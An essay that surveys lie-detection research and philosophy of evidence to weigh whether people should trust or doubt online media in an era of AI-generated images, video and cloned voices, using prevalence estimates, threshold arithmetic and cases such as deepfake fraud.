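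The theory also offers an explanation for the 54 percent. People judge speakers by overall demeanor, which has little to do with honesty, so nearly every judge gets smooth liars and awkward but truthful speakers wrong. A small number of very bad liars, whom nearly everyone catches, lift the average slightly above chance. Hartwig and Bond's *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) examined whether judges rely on the wrong signs or whether good signs hardly exist. Levine notes that, by their results, people tend to rely more on the more informative signs, which suggests that good signs are scarce.

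Judges are most likely to wrongly suspect speakers who badly want to be believed, as an innocent suspect would. When judges could see speakers but not hear them, they called 54 percent of ordinary speakers truthful, but only 47 percent of those with a special reason to want to be believed. Bond and DePaulo conclude that such people look deceptive whether or not they are lying.

Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch liars by watching them. In a 2002 study by Park, Levine and others, people who described how they had discovered a lie mostly cited confessions, physical evidence or other people's accounts, and they often found out days or months after the lie. Questioning a speaker helps only if the answers include something that can be checked. According to Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection*, questioning alone makes observers more inclined to believe the speaker but no more accurate.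 Structured methods, such as holding back evidence in an interview or scoring a statement for detail, can reach about 70 percent accuracy, but each case needs an interviewer or a trained scorer.

### What suspicion did to trained investigators

Police detectives have practice at doubting people. *He's Guilty!* (Meissner and Kassin, 2002) compared 44 investigators from Florida and Ontario with 20 untrained students and 20 students who had received interrogation training. Each person watched eight men deny involvement in a crime that four of them had committed. As in an earlier study by Kassin and Fong, the viewers learned beforehand that between a quarter and three quarters of the suspects were lying.

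Training and experience made people more likely to judge a suspect deceitful, but no better at telling the guilty from the innocent. Meissner and Kassin used signal detection measures to separate the two effects, and the tendency to see deception became known as investigator bias. The investigators were also more confident than the students. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) recall that in an earlier study, students trained in the Reid technique, an interrogation method, were less accurate and more confident than untrained ones.

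*A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) mentions that detectives may care more about catching liars than about avoiding false alarms. But someone who knowingly accepts more false alarms to catch more liars should be less sure of each accusation, and the investigators were more sure. The bias would matter less if a judgment of deceit only led to further checks, but investigators use it to decide whether to interrogate the person as a guilty suspect.

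It is still unclear how general the bias is. When experts and laypeople judged the same messages in the studies Bond and DePaulo reviewed, experts called 54 percent truthful and laypeople 56 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across all studies the gap was wider, 52 against 56 percent, but the two groups were often judging different speakers. Bond and DePaulo add that student judges usually assess fellow students, while police assess outsiders, so some of the experts' suspicion may come from a lack of sympathy with the people they judge. The evidence that experts are no more accurate than laypeople is stronger. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman maintain that a minority of professionals are very good at detecting the lies they know best, such as suspects' lies about crimes, but that Bond and DePaulo disagree.

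Suspicion can also rise without anyone intending it. *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions* tested a technique meant to expose liars, in which people give their account backwards. Observers who watched these accounts tended to judge them as lies, while those who watched accounts in the normal order tended to judge them as true. Neither group was better at telling lies from truths. The result also shows that truth bias can reverse, although Levine has never seen that in his own data.

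### Does suspicion only move errors around?

According to Levine, suspicion lowers accuracy on truths and raises it on lies, and these effects cancel out when there are as many lies as truths. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes a large replication that found a similar pattern for people's general trust in others. More trusting people showed more truth bias but were no more or less accurate.

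Mariëlle Stel and colleagues reported in 2020 that participants they had made distrustful rated honest speakers as more deceitful than liars, by 0.89 standard deviations in one study and 2.09 in another. Stel's team attributed this partly to false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine doubts this explanation because signs such as blinking or looking away carry almost no information, so relying on them should make a judge guess, not get most answers backwards. The studies used few speakers, and he suspects they were unusual. In *Response* (2021), Stel and van Dijk stand by the finding. The two sides disagree about whether general distrust harms accuracy or has no effect on it, but neither thinks it helps people tell honest speakers from liars.

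Stel and van Dijk work from Chris Street's adaptive account, a rival to truth-default theory. It holds that people use good evidence about a particular statement when they have it, and otherwise make an educated guess from what they know of the situation. Truth bias is a sensible guess in a mostly honest world. According to *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims, the guess can become a lie bias where people expect lies. Street's account is close to the formula for the best threshold, in which the believed share of fakes counts for more when evidence is weak.

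The two theories differ on what happens to someone who keeps hearing that AI has flooded the internet. In Street's account, the news changes that person's guess about every unclear item. In Levine's, it is a standing trigger that makes people ask a question they would not otherwise have asked. Both could be right, because nobody asked the research assistants in Levine's example to judge anything, whereas Street's educated guess best fits people who have to give an answer.

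Another objection is to the assumption that people's first response is to tell the truth. In *The Truth Comes Naturally! Does It?*, Verschuere and Shalvi (2014) propose that truth-telling is the natural response when people have no clear motive to lie, but that lying may become automatic when it brings a large profit. If so, the case for trusting by default is weakest where deception is profitable.

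Several of these disputes depend on how researchers score the answers. *Deceptively simple* explains that percent correct mixes ability with bias when truths and lies are unequal in number. Zloteanu and Vuorre therefore recommend fitting signal detection models to individual answers and allowing for differences between judges and between speakers, because a few unusual speakers can otherwise produce a false result.

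The choice of accuracy measure matters less in ordinary tests with equal numbers of truths and lies. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalyzes 14 experiments with 32,776 judgments and reports that percent correct and d′ rank results almost identically. But the raw and signal detection measures of bias diverged, so the paper recommends calculating both. This divergence complicates research on suspicion, which is a question about bias.

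### Where AI media resemble lies

Lie detection and the detection of AI media are most alike in how people judge. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), listeners were confident but generally unable to detect synthetic speech, and hints meant to change their suspicion made no significant difference. Real recordings that look strange, like the frame of Netanyahu's hand, resemble the awkward honest speaker whom nearly everyone disbelieves. People who become more suspicious will doubt such recordings first.

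People also accept AI output without questioning it when nothing prompts them to doubt it. Levine (2026), in *Automated Trust*, opens with students who used references that AI had invented. He considers fact-checking the best way to find out whether something is true, but people must first think to check.

Lies and fakes are less alike in how rare they are. Most lies come from a few prolific liars, and when liars are caught, the people they deceived shun them and warn others. Producers of fakes face little of this. Content farms, which publish cheap material in bulk for advertising money, post AI images in large numbers, according to PsyPost's *The psychology behind the deceptive power of AI-generated images on Facebook*. A feed made up mostly of such material would belong in the bottom row of the table, where the suspicious judge does better. The 60 and 48 percent therefore support trust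 only in streams where fakes are a minority. Some synthetic images are not lies, so the share of fakes in a feed can be much higher than the share of deceptions.

Social pressure also differs. Calling a statement a lie accuses the person who made it, and *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* notes that people typically avoid such accusations. A viewer who types "AI" under a stranger's video faces little social risk, even though the comment may accuse a real witness of fraud. Truth bias may therefore be weaker toward strangers' posts than in face-to-face experiments, though those experiments can't settle this.

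A lie also leaves less to examine than a file does. The judges in Bond and DePaulo's studies had to decide on the spot from the speaker's words and manner alone. A video stays available, so an investigator can compare it with other footage of the same place, trace its first posting, or look for a watermark or a signed record of its origin. People discover most lies through evidence of this kind, and with AI media some of it can be in the file itself.

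## The case that general suspicion does more harm than good

People who rate news headlines lean slightly toward doubt, whereas judges in lie-detection experiments usually lean toward belief. A group of cognitive and social scientists, including Alberto Acerbi, Sacha Altay, Hugo Mercier, Jan Pfänder and Felix Simon, argues that making people more doubtful of news would do more harm than good. Altay co-wrote all four of their main works on the subject, so these are closer to one sustained argument than to four independent findings. Most of their evidence concerns false news, though they have also applied the argument to AI.

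Critics of general suspicion start from the premise that most of the news people see is reliable, so extra doubt applied to everything will fall mostly on things that are true.

### How much a little lost trust costs

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Research note*, collected estimates of how much of people's news comes from unreliable sources. For online news in the United States, the estimates run from 0.7 to 6 percent. They are 4 to 5 percent for France, about 1 percent for Germany and 0.1 percent for the United Kingdom. Most of these studies count by source, so they count even accurate stories as misinformation if the site has a record of publishing false, deceptive or extremely partisan news.

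Acerbi and colleagues then built a simulation with 1,000 artificial readers, each with 1,000 chances to come across a news item. A few readers see a great deal of news and most see little, as in real life. Each item has a 5 percent chance of being misinformation. On average, readers accept 60 percent of the reliable items and 30 percent of the misinformation, roughly as people do in experiments. The population's score is the number of reliable items accepted minus the number of false ones accepted, as a percentage of all items. With these settings, the score is 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 30, or 55.5.

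If a program stopped everyone from believing any misinformation, the score would rise to 57. Acerbi and colleagues report that raising belief in reliable news by one percentage point, from 60 to 61, would do as much good. Their own formula gives about 1.6 points, but the difference hardly affects the conclusion. Even if readers accepted 90 percent of misinformation instead of 30, ending that belief would do only as much good as raising belief in reliable news by four or five points.

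By the same arithmetic, a warning that cut belief in misinformation by ten points and belief in reliable news by one point would lower the score, because misinformation is only a twentieth of the news. Blanket suspicion would lower it further. In the two-curve model, accepting 60 percent of reliable news and 30 percent of misinformation corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8. If readers with that ability grow suspicious enough to accept only 20 percent of misinformation, they will accept only about 47 percent of reliable news, and the score will fall from 55.5 to about 44. With both errors equally bad, this change would do more good than harm only if more than about 56 percent of the news were false.

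Acerbi and colleagues tested whether believing misinformation does further damage by eroding trust in reliable news or by helping misinformation spread. In one version of the simulation, accepting misinformation makes readers reject more reliable news, and accepting reliable news makes them reject more misinformation. Even when the first effect was 100 times as strong as the second, readers remained more likely to accept reliable news than misinformation, and a one-point gain in belief in reliable news still did more good than ending belief in misinformation. In another version, each item that a reader accepts makes more items of its kind circulate. Misinformation became common only when its effect was 100 times as strong as that of reliable news. Acerbi and colleagues consider this highly unrealistic, though the simulation can't test that judgment.

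A more serious difficulty is that the score gives every item the same weight. A reader who believed everything would score 90, far above the average reader in the simulation. As in the earlier worked example, that result will seem wrong to anyone who thinks some falsehoods do exceptional harm. At a prevalence of 5 percent, the suspicious shift described above would be worthwhile if believing a false item were about 24 times as bad as rejecting a true one.

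Acerbi and colleagues doubt that the imbalance is so large. They cite studies in which misinformation, even about COVID-19, had little effect on what people did. They also argue that a reliable report could contradict any piece of misinformation, so that believing the report does as much good as believing the misinformation does harm. But the good only offsets the harm if the correction reaches the same person in time. A correction does not help an accountant who has already sent money to a scammer using a cloned voice, though that is fraud, which the simulation did not cover.

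### Why Pfänder and Altay see more room to raise belief

The simulation's acceptance rates are assumptions. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) is a meta-analysis of experiments that measured how accurate participants judged real headlines to be. It covers 303 effect sizes (standardized results, several of which can come from one group of participants) from 67 papers, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Europeans and Americans make up 88 percent of the participants and Africans 2 percent.

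People rated true headlines well above false ones. The gap, which Pfänder and Altay call discernment, was 1.12 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and 298 of the 303 results were in the same direction. Cohen's d compares average ratings, so it isn't the same as d′, but 1.12 is still striking next to the d′ of 0.24 that Bond and DePaulo found for lies. Pfänder and Altay suggest that news offers better clues than a speaker's manner does. False stories tend to be more sensational and more politically slanted, and the outlets that people trust least publish more falsehoods.

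Pfänder and Altay's other main figure is a skepticism bias of d = 0.32. They measured how far people's ratings were from perfect, separately for true and false headlines, and subtracted the error on false headlines from the error on true ones. A positive bias means that people doubt true news more than they believe false news. They give the example of a study in which people accept 50 percent of true headlines and 20 percent of false ones. The errors are 50 and 20 points, so the bias is +30. In a study where people accept 80 percent of true headlines and 50 percent of false ones, the errors are 20 and 50 points, so the bias is −30, toward belief. Discernment is 30 points in both studies.

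The bias is small and far from universal. It was positive in 203 of the 303 results. Pfänder and Altay had individual ratings from 42,074 participants, of whom 59 percent leaned toward doubt and 35 percent toward belief.

Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to raise belief in true news than to lower belief in false news, because people's ratings of true news are further from perfect. The difference is slight, though. On a scale from 0 to 1, the unweighted average rating was 0.60 for true headlines and 0.36 for false ones, so belief in true news could rise by 0.40 and belief in false news could fall by 0.36. The stronger part of their argument is that people see much more true news than false. They point out that, for this reason, doubting true news would distort people's beliefs more even if the two errors were the same size.

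Belief in true news has more room to rise, but that doesn't mean it is easy to raise, though there is some evidence that it can be done. In an experiment with 3,919 Americans, tips encouraging trust in reliable news made people accept and share more true stories (Altay, De Angelis and Hoes, 2024, *Media literacy tips promoting reliable news improve discernment and enhance trust in traditional media*). Pfänder and Altay worry that other programs lower belief in false news only by making people doubt everything, but this isn't true of all of them. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculation improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news across 33 experiments.

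### What people lose when they doubt everything

Mercier's broader argument begins with evolution. In *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, he explains that animals go on listening to each other only if listening benefits them on average. Animals that couldn't tell good messages from bad would do better to ignore them all. Chimpanzees, he says, usually ignore someone who points to help them find something, because they have little reason to trust one another. Humans can take in far more from others because they can check what they hear and who is telling them. In this account, our ancestors started out suspicious, and good judgment allowed them to trust. Mercier admits that this history is partly conjecture, since nobody knows how those ancestors communicated.

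A person who doubts everything avoids being fooled but learns almost nothing that they haven't seen for themselves. Such doubt can look like careful thinking. *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* found that students who scored high on open-minded thinking rated both true and false news less reliable.

People who no longer trust evidence still have political opinions, and they are likely to base them on loyalty instead. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of research on AI and elections, describe partisanship as a filter that people often acquire early in life, and expect supporters to accept a politician's convenient denial with or without evidence. The meta-analysis partly supports this. People were no worse at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines went against their politics, but they showed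 a clear skepticism bias toward those headlines (about 0.58) and none toward headlines that suited them. This doesn't show that an increase in general doubt would make people more partisan, which none of these researchers has tested.

General suspicion harms public life by leaving fewer facts that both sides accept. Voters can't remove a politician for bad conduct unless they know what the politician did, and Simon and Altay cite several studies linking a better-informed public to better performance by those in office. Rulers with something to hide may therefore only need to spread doubt. Mercier gives the example of the German government in the Second World War, which knew that Germans no longer believed its propaganda but tried to discredit the BBC so that they wouldn't believe anyone else. He thinks this strategy works only where people had little trust to begin with.

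Simon and Altay see little evidence so far that generative AI has caused widespread doubt about all information. They think people may instead become choosier and rely more on sources they already trust. They cite a 2024 study by Thorson in which alarming coverage of misinformation reduced trust in news on social media but increased trust in print news. They also say they don't want to overstate the dangers of alarmism, and allow that overreacting to AI may do less harm in the long run than underreacting. People who make this case are confident that general suspicion would do harm, but much less confident that it is spreading.

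### Headlines, scales and video

The skepticism bias depends partly on which falsehoods researchers use. Nearly all the studies in the meta-analysis took their false headlines from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, which may tend to pick blatant falsehoods that are easy to reject. Three papers came closer to everyday reading by collecting fresh headlines automatically from news outlets and having participants rate them soon after publication. Across these papers, with 53 effect sizes and 10,170 participants, all in the United States, people were worse at telling true from false than in the other studies and leaned toward belief. If the three papers are the better guide, people have more room to improve on false news than on true news, and the case against suspicion depends entirely on how rare false news is.

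The bias also varied with the rating scale. It was 0.51 in studies with a four-point scale and close to zero in studies with a seven-point one, which Pfänder and Altay say is hard to interpret. The main results held under different ways of calculating effect sizes, and under d′ and c in the studies for which they had individual ratings. Small studies tended to report more discernment than large ones, which can be a sign of publication bias, but they did not tend to report more skepticism.

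The experiments, like those in lie-detection research, often use equal numbers of true and false items and ask people directly about accuracy. Pfänder and Altay suspect that people scrolling through a feed are less discerning, and perhaps also less skeptical.

None of this was about AI video. Someone reading a headline can ask whether the story is plausible, but a generated clip of an ordinary event may give no such clue. The case for trust then depends almost entirely on how common fakes are, and it is stronger where they are rare. The table applies the simulation's score to larger shares of false items, keeping the 30 percent acceptance rate.

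| Share of items that are false | Rise in belief in true items that does as much good as ending all belief in false ones | Fall in belief in false items needed to make up for a one-point loss on true ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 points | 19 points |
| 10% | 3.3 points | 9 points |
| 25% | 10 points | 3 points |
| 50% | 30 points | 1 point |

The argument from reliable news diets no longer holds if misinformation makes up 50 percent of the news people consume. The estimates behind the 5 percent figure come from wealthy democracies and date from 2016 to 2021, before today's generators. They also leave out individuals' own posts, group chats and memes, where many AI clips circulate. Acerbi and colleagues add that misinformation is rare partly because people work to keep it rare, and they want that work to continue.

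In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) don't expect AI to make misinformation much more influential. False stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, and most people ignored them. A small group of highly active users, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, consumes most misinformation. Demand and attention limit how much people consume, so a larger supply should make little difference. By their estimate, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content to tip the balance toward misinformation.

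This reply works well for false news that people go looking for, but it is weaker for short videos, which a platform's algorithm can show to people who never asked for them. Estimates of how much online content AI produces also can't simply replace the 5 percent in the table, because many AI-generated items aren't lies.

If Simon and Altay are right that people will turn to sources they already trust, established news outlets may lose little, and the harm will fall on unknown witnesses. The estimates of news diets omit these witnesses' posts, so a viewer can't use those estimates to judge how often to believe such people.

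## The case for starting from doubt, and the case for judging sources

People who argue for doubt are worried about the pictures and clips that strangers post on social media, not the reliable news diet behind the case for trust. On December 31, 2025, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, posted a 20-slide memo about such images. He wrote that for most of his life he could safely assume photographs and videos were largely accurate records of real moments. He argued that people would now have to stop automatically believing their eyes and start with skepticism, a change he expected to be uncomfortable and take years.

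According to The Decoder's *Instagram CEO argues humans must override their instinct to trust*, Mosseri also referred to *Talking to Strangers*, Malcolm Gladwell's book popularizing Levine's truth-default theory. Gladwell defends the default, arguing that people gain far more from easy cooperation than they lose through occasional deception. Mosseri thinks AI has changed that trade-off. But his company has an interest in the matter. Malik (2026), in *What is Instagram's Adam Mosseri really saying in his year end memo*, reads the memo as a bid to make Instagram the referee of what is real.

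Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has spent more than twenty years telling real images from forged ones. A *New York Times* profile, excerpted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Fake?* (2026), describes a lecture in which fakes from the war in Ukraine were still fairly easy to spot, those from Gaza were much better, and by the start of the Iran war short AI clips were essentially indistinguishable from real footage. Farid now says he doesn't trust his own eyes, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). Huxiu's *全球顶尖深伪专家法里德不再相信自己的眼睛* (2026), a Chinese article on the same profile, reports that he has lately failed even tests he set himself.

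If even Farid can't tell by looking whether such clips are fake, most viewers have almost no ability to do so (a d′ close to zero), so the right verdict depends on how common fakes are and how much harm each kind of error does.

### How much of what people see is synthetic

Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). This expert estimate may be too high for an ordinary feed, because governments, journalists, police and human rights groups send Farid material they already doubt, so he sees far more fakes than most people do. He may also be counting authentic footage with a false caption as fake.

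Counts on individual platforms give lower figures. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, such as #health, #history and #trump, in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, compared with about 5 percent on Instagram. More than 80 percent of the AI items looked photorealistic. For text, *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the detection company Pangram found signs of AI in 41 percent of long LinkedIn posts. Pangram has a commercial interest in high figures, and its count may include posts that people wrote and then polished with a chatbot.

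Fact-checkers' records suggest the share is rising. Full Fact suspected AI in four of the checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026). Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that by October 2026, AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checked. Like AFP's count, this is a share of what fact-checkers chose to check, not of what people see in their feeds. The charity also found that people misuse genuine information more often than they fabricate it.

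Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, note that earlier research had mostly studied what AI misinformation might do and paid less attention to how common it is. They analyzed 91,452 misleading posts that X users had flagged through Community Notes, the platform's system of crowd-written corrections. These data can be used to compare AI fakes with other falsehoods, but not to estimate the share of fakes among all posts, because they leave out posts that nobody flagged.

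The choice of estimate matters a great deal. The table applies the formula for the best threshold to each estimate, assuming a viewer with a d′ of 1 who considers both errors equally bad.

| Stream | Estimated share of synthetic or fake items | Real items this viewer should reject | Fakes this viewer would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Instagram search results, June 2025 | 5% | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| Top TikTok search results, June 2025 | 25% | 5% | 27% |
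| Long LinkedIn posts, 2026 | 41% | 19% | 55% |
| Widely viewed online content (Farid) | 50% | 31% | 69% |

Someone who applied Farid's figure to the Instagram results would wrongly reject nearly a third of the real posts, while the best threshold would reject almost none. The level of suspicion that suits one stream is therefore wrong for another, which is a problem for anyone who recommends a single attitude to "what we see online", whether trusting or doubtful.

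None of these streams is a particular person's feed. Stanusch and colleagues chose search results because feeds respond to behavior. Someone who lingers on AI clips gets more of them, and someone who skips them probably gets fewer. Two people on the same app could reasonably start from different assumptions, and neither can easily find out how much of their own feed is AI-generated.

### What a missed fake can cost

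Doubt can make sense even where fakes are rare, if believing one could do enough harm. In 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong transferred $25 million after a deepfake video call (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026, *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation*). Farid told his students that a criminal without technical skill now needs only a still photograph and ten seconds of audio to impersonate someone online. According to Huxiu, scammers have used a cloned voice against Farid himself, and he and his wife have agreed on a code word.

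If confirming a payment by telephone costs a company $50 in staff time and always exposes any fraud, then a call about a $25 million payment is worth making when more than one such request in 500,000 is fraudulent. Every plausible estimate of the fraud rate is higher than that.

This is the strongest argument for starting from doubt, but the doubt it justifies does little harm only because the worker can resolve it. The worker only needs to hold the money back until a colleague confirms the order through a channel the caller doesn't control, which doesn't require deciding that the caller is a deepfake or distrusting video calls in general. Someone watching a stranger's clip of an explosion often has nobody to call, so the same doubt may end in disbelief.

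The 54 experts whom Loth and colleagues surveyed gave cloned audio the highest average threat rating in finance, 5.65 out of 7, although video and text scored too close to it to tell them apart. In health they rated AI-generated text highest, at 5.80. Only about one in eight of the experts contacted replied, and those already worried about AI may have been more likely to do so. Still, it makes sense that the danger differs between fields. A cloned voice gets past an identity check, and a second check can fix that, but a false medical claim does the same harm whether a person or a machine wrote it.

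Errors about public events can also do great harm. In 2023, a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon erased more than $500 billion from the stock market within minutes, though only briefly, according to the *Times* profile. AlgoSoc's *Not Just Fake News* (2026) describes a deepfake from early in the war in Ukraine that showed President Volodymyr Zelensky announcing a surrender. A soldier who believed it might have laid down his weapons. But a soldier who disbelieved all such videos might ignore a real order to cease fire, and people would die from that error too. Doubting a real wartime order can therefore do as much harm as believing a fake one, which isn't true of payment requests.

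Farid is still confident that he can solve almost any case, but each one takes time, and he estimates that the average social media post has a half-life of under 90 seconds. "Within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over," he told his students. If checks arrive that late, what viewers end up believing depends mostly on their first reaction, so advocates of doubt conclude that this reaction should be skeptical. But the delay also harms authentic footage, because a viewer who has dismissed a real video is just as unlikely to see the later proof that it was real.

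### What a video can still prove

The philosopher Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that videos carry less information when convincing fakes become common. He uses Brian Skyrms's account of information, in which a signal carries information about an event if it changes the probability that the event happened.

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a missile has hit a certain bridge. If it has, a video will appear 90 percent of the time. If it hasn't, someone will post a convincing fake 1 percent of the time. Seeing a video should then raise the viewer's estimate from 10 to about 91 percent. But if cheap generators raise the chance of a fake from 1 to 30 percent, the same video should raise the estimate only to 25 percent.

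In the second case the missile may really have hit the bridge, and a viewer who believes the video would then be right, but the video gives them a much weaker reason for the belief. In *Real Fakes*, Keith Harris distinguishes this effect from two more familiar ones, making people believe falsehoods and stopping them from believing truths. This effect weakens warrant, which is whatever makes a true belief count as knowledge.

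Taylor Matthews goes further in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*. The title refers to a thought experiment about a traveler in a district full of barn façades who happens to look at the only real barn. The traveler correctly believes it is a barn, but only by luck. Matthews argues that beliefs from video can be lucky in the same way while sophisticated deepfakes are still rare. Nearly all of these beliefs may be true, but each is unsafe because the viewer could easily have been watching a fake.

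Matthews's argument matters less than it seems to for a viewer deciding how readily to believe a video, because a belief can be worth holding even if it doesn't count as knowledge. If 99 videos in 100 are authentic, a viewer who rejects them all because none is safe gives up 99 true beliefs to avoid one false belief.

People learn much of what they know from testimony, meaning what others tell them. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Regina Rini argues that audio and video recordings have kept testimony honest. Sometimes they do this directly, as when a tape contradicts a politician's denial. More often, they give speakers who know they may be recorded a reason to tell the truth in the first place.

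On Rini's account, recordings could independently check testimony because watching a video was close to seeing the event, so viewers didn't have to trust anybody. Once viewers know that the video may be a deepfake, they have to trust whoever made it or guess how likely a fake is. The recording becomes one more piece of testimony, and Rini doubts that testimony can independently check other testimony. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, finds this a more substantial worry than Fallis's.

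Neither argument shows that general doubt is the remedy. The check Rini describes works because speakers expect their audience to believe a recording. If the public starts from doubt, speakers lose that reason to be honest, even where few fakes circulate. Her argument therefore applies to blanket suspicion at least as much as to deepfakes.

### Asking who stands behind an item

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) denies that viewers ever relied on recordings alone. He draws on Dominic Lopes, a philosopher of photography, who asked why people still trusted news photographs after digital editing had made them easy to alter. Lopes answered that this trust rested on a community with rules, because in fields such as journalism and forensics "photo-manipulation is unprofessional, and is punished".

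Habgood-Coote connects this to Sanford Goldberg's work on instruments. Someone reading a thermometer depends on the people who designed, made and maintained it, even though they seem to depend only on an object, because the reading is only as good as those people's work. Goldberg calls this diffuse dependence, because it rests on a whole practice rather than on any single person. People depend on others in the same way when they dismiss a rumor because they assume they would have heard by now from newspapers, broadcasters or gossip if it were true.

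On this view, how much we should believe video depends on the reliability of the filming, editing and publishing practices behind it. A deepfake passed off as real breaks the rules of those practices and makes them less reliable, and Habgood-Coote accepts that video then deserves less belief. But the practices were never perfectly reliable. In the 1860s the American photographer William Mumler sold portraits in which his customers' dead relatives seemed to appear as ghosts.

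Habgood-Coote also objects to the way people talk about deepfakes. The usual story, which he calls the "Epistemic Apocalypse," is that deepfakes will have terrible effects, that nothing like this has happened before, and that only technology can help. He thinks this story distracts people from the social problem of enforcing good norms and focuses them on the hypothetical technical problem of detecting a perfect fake. If Chesney and Citron are right, such talk also increases the liar's dividend. Habgood-Coote still sees important reasons for pessimism about the practices themselves.

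Habgood-Coote acknowledges Rini's reply that anyone who ranks videos by the reliability of their sources has already admitted that video has become a kind of testimony. He answers that testimony may not need an outside check, because people can compare several accounts with one another. The research on how people discover lies gives him some support, since other people's accounts were one of the main ways they did so.

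Fallis's argument fits well with judging sources. In the bridge example, suppose a newsroom that examines its footage would publish real video of a hit as often as anyone else, but would publish a fake only 2 percent of the time when there was no hit. Its video would raise the probability of a hit from 10 to 83 percent, while a clip from an unknown account in the same world would raise it to 25 percent. Fakes have reduced what a video proves by itself, but knowing something about who published it recovers most of the loss.

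The two most prominent advocates of doubt also recommend judging sources. Mosseri wrote that the focus will have to shift to "who says something instead of what is being said", and he wants platforms to reveal more about the people behind accounts. Farid told Amna Nawaz in PBS's *On 'Settle In,' Hany Farid and Amna Nawaz discuss spotting manipulated images* that he would rather wait until the next morning for an accurate report than believe a lie in the meantime. He doesn't consider social media a reliable source at all.

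Norms have less force outside the professions that Lopes described. An editor can dismiss a photographer for faking a picture, but an anonymous account that loses its audience can start again under a new name. According to Stanusch and colleagues, more than 80 percent of the AI items on TikTok came from accounts that specialize in automated production. No professional body disciplines these accounts, but viewers can learn to spot them, because a page that posts only generated clips is easier to recognize than any one of the clips. On Instagram such accounts produced only a little over 15 percent of the AI items, so checking accounts would catch far fewer there.

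Respected institutions also make mistakes. Huxiu mentions AI-generated writing that got past literary prizes and well-known magazines, and a new book about AI's threat to truth that contained references invented by AI.

### Whether an ordinary viewer can do it

Someone who scrolls past 300 items a day would need ten hours to spend two minutes investigating the source of each, and nobody will do that. It is more realistic to judge sources once, in advance, by choosing which outlets and accounts to follow, and then to believe or doubt their posts accordingly. Feeds that fill up with strangers' posts undermine this habit. When Nawaz pointed out to Farid that most Americans get news from social media, Farid agreed that he was asking for an enormous change of culture.

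Public-awareness tools tend to reach the people who need them least. A third of the experts in Loth and colleagues' survey said that these tools mainly reach people who are already technically confident. Huxiu's article describes the effort of verifying everything as a "reality tax" that only people with free time, education and money can bear. Doubting by default takes no effort, which is a large part of its appeal.

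Another obstacle to judging sources is that some people are unwilling to do it. A reader of Malik's blog wrote that a New Zealand news site had posted an article about homeless elderly people on Facebook, with a picture of an old couple in sleeping bags at a bus terminus. Some commenters declared the picture fake and concluded that New Zealand had no such problem. They used their doubt about the picture as a reason not to judge the article, which was one click away and included statistics and quotations from officials. This is only one reader's account, and it doesn't establish whether the picture was real.

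Judging sources also depends on having sources that people trust, and Goldstein and Lohn conceded that Americans are divided over which sources to trust. In Britain, 48 percent of the public say political misinformation has affected their trust in institutions such as the government and parliament, according to Gulf Today.

Sometimes every available source is a party to the dispute. After a Tomahawk missile killed more than 150 people at the elementary school in Minab, President Trump suggested that it might have been another country's. CBS News reported that Iran released video as evidence that the missile was American. Both governments had an interest in the answer, so knowing who released the video couldn't settle whose missile it was. People had to examine what the video showed, or find someone independent who could.

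### Witnesses whom nobody vouches for

In May 2020 the Minneapolis police first said that George Floyd had died after a "medical incident". Darnella Frazier, a 17-year-old bystander, had filmed an officer kneeling on his neck, and her video overturned that account. She had no institutional backing, and few of the people who believed the video knew who she was. Rini has in mind cases like this, where a recording refutes someone with far more standing. Habgood-Coote could answer that news organizations and other recordings later supported Frazier's video, but they did so only after it had persuaded enough people to look into the death.

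A strict rule about sources would have worked against her. Huxiu's article advises readers not to rush to believe anything if they can't find a person responsible for it. That is sensible advice about payments or medical claims, but applied to footage from a war or a police stop, it favors governments and established media over the people who happened to be there. Blanket suspicion also puts unknown witnesses at a disadvantage, so it is no better than judging sources in this respect.

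Several strangers can sometimes make up for the lack of one trusted source. In the example of the bridge, a clip from an unknown account raises the probability of a hit from 10 to 25 percent. A second independent clip raises it to 50 percent, and a third to 75. This works only if the clips are independent, and one person with a generator can now invent three views of the same strike. Until someone establishes that three people filmed from three places, a careful viewer will treat the three clips as little better than one.

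## How well people tell real from synthetic media

When nobody vouches for a clip, viewers have little except the clip itself to judge it by. In most recent experiments, participants identified between half and three quarters of the synthetic items and mistook between a fifth and almost half of the authentic ones for synthetic.

### Clips from recent generators

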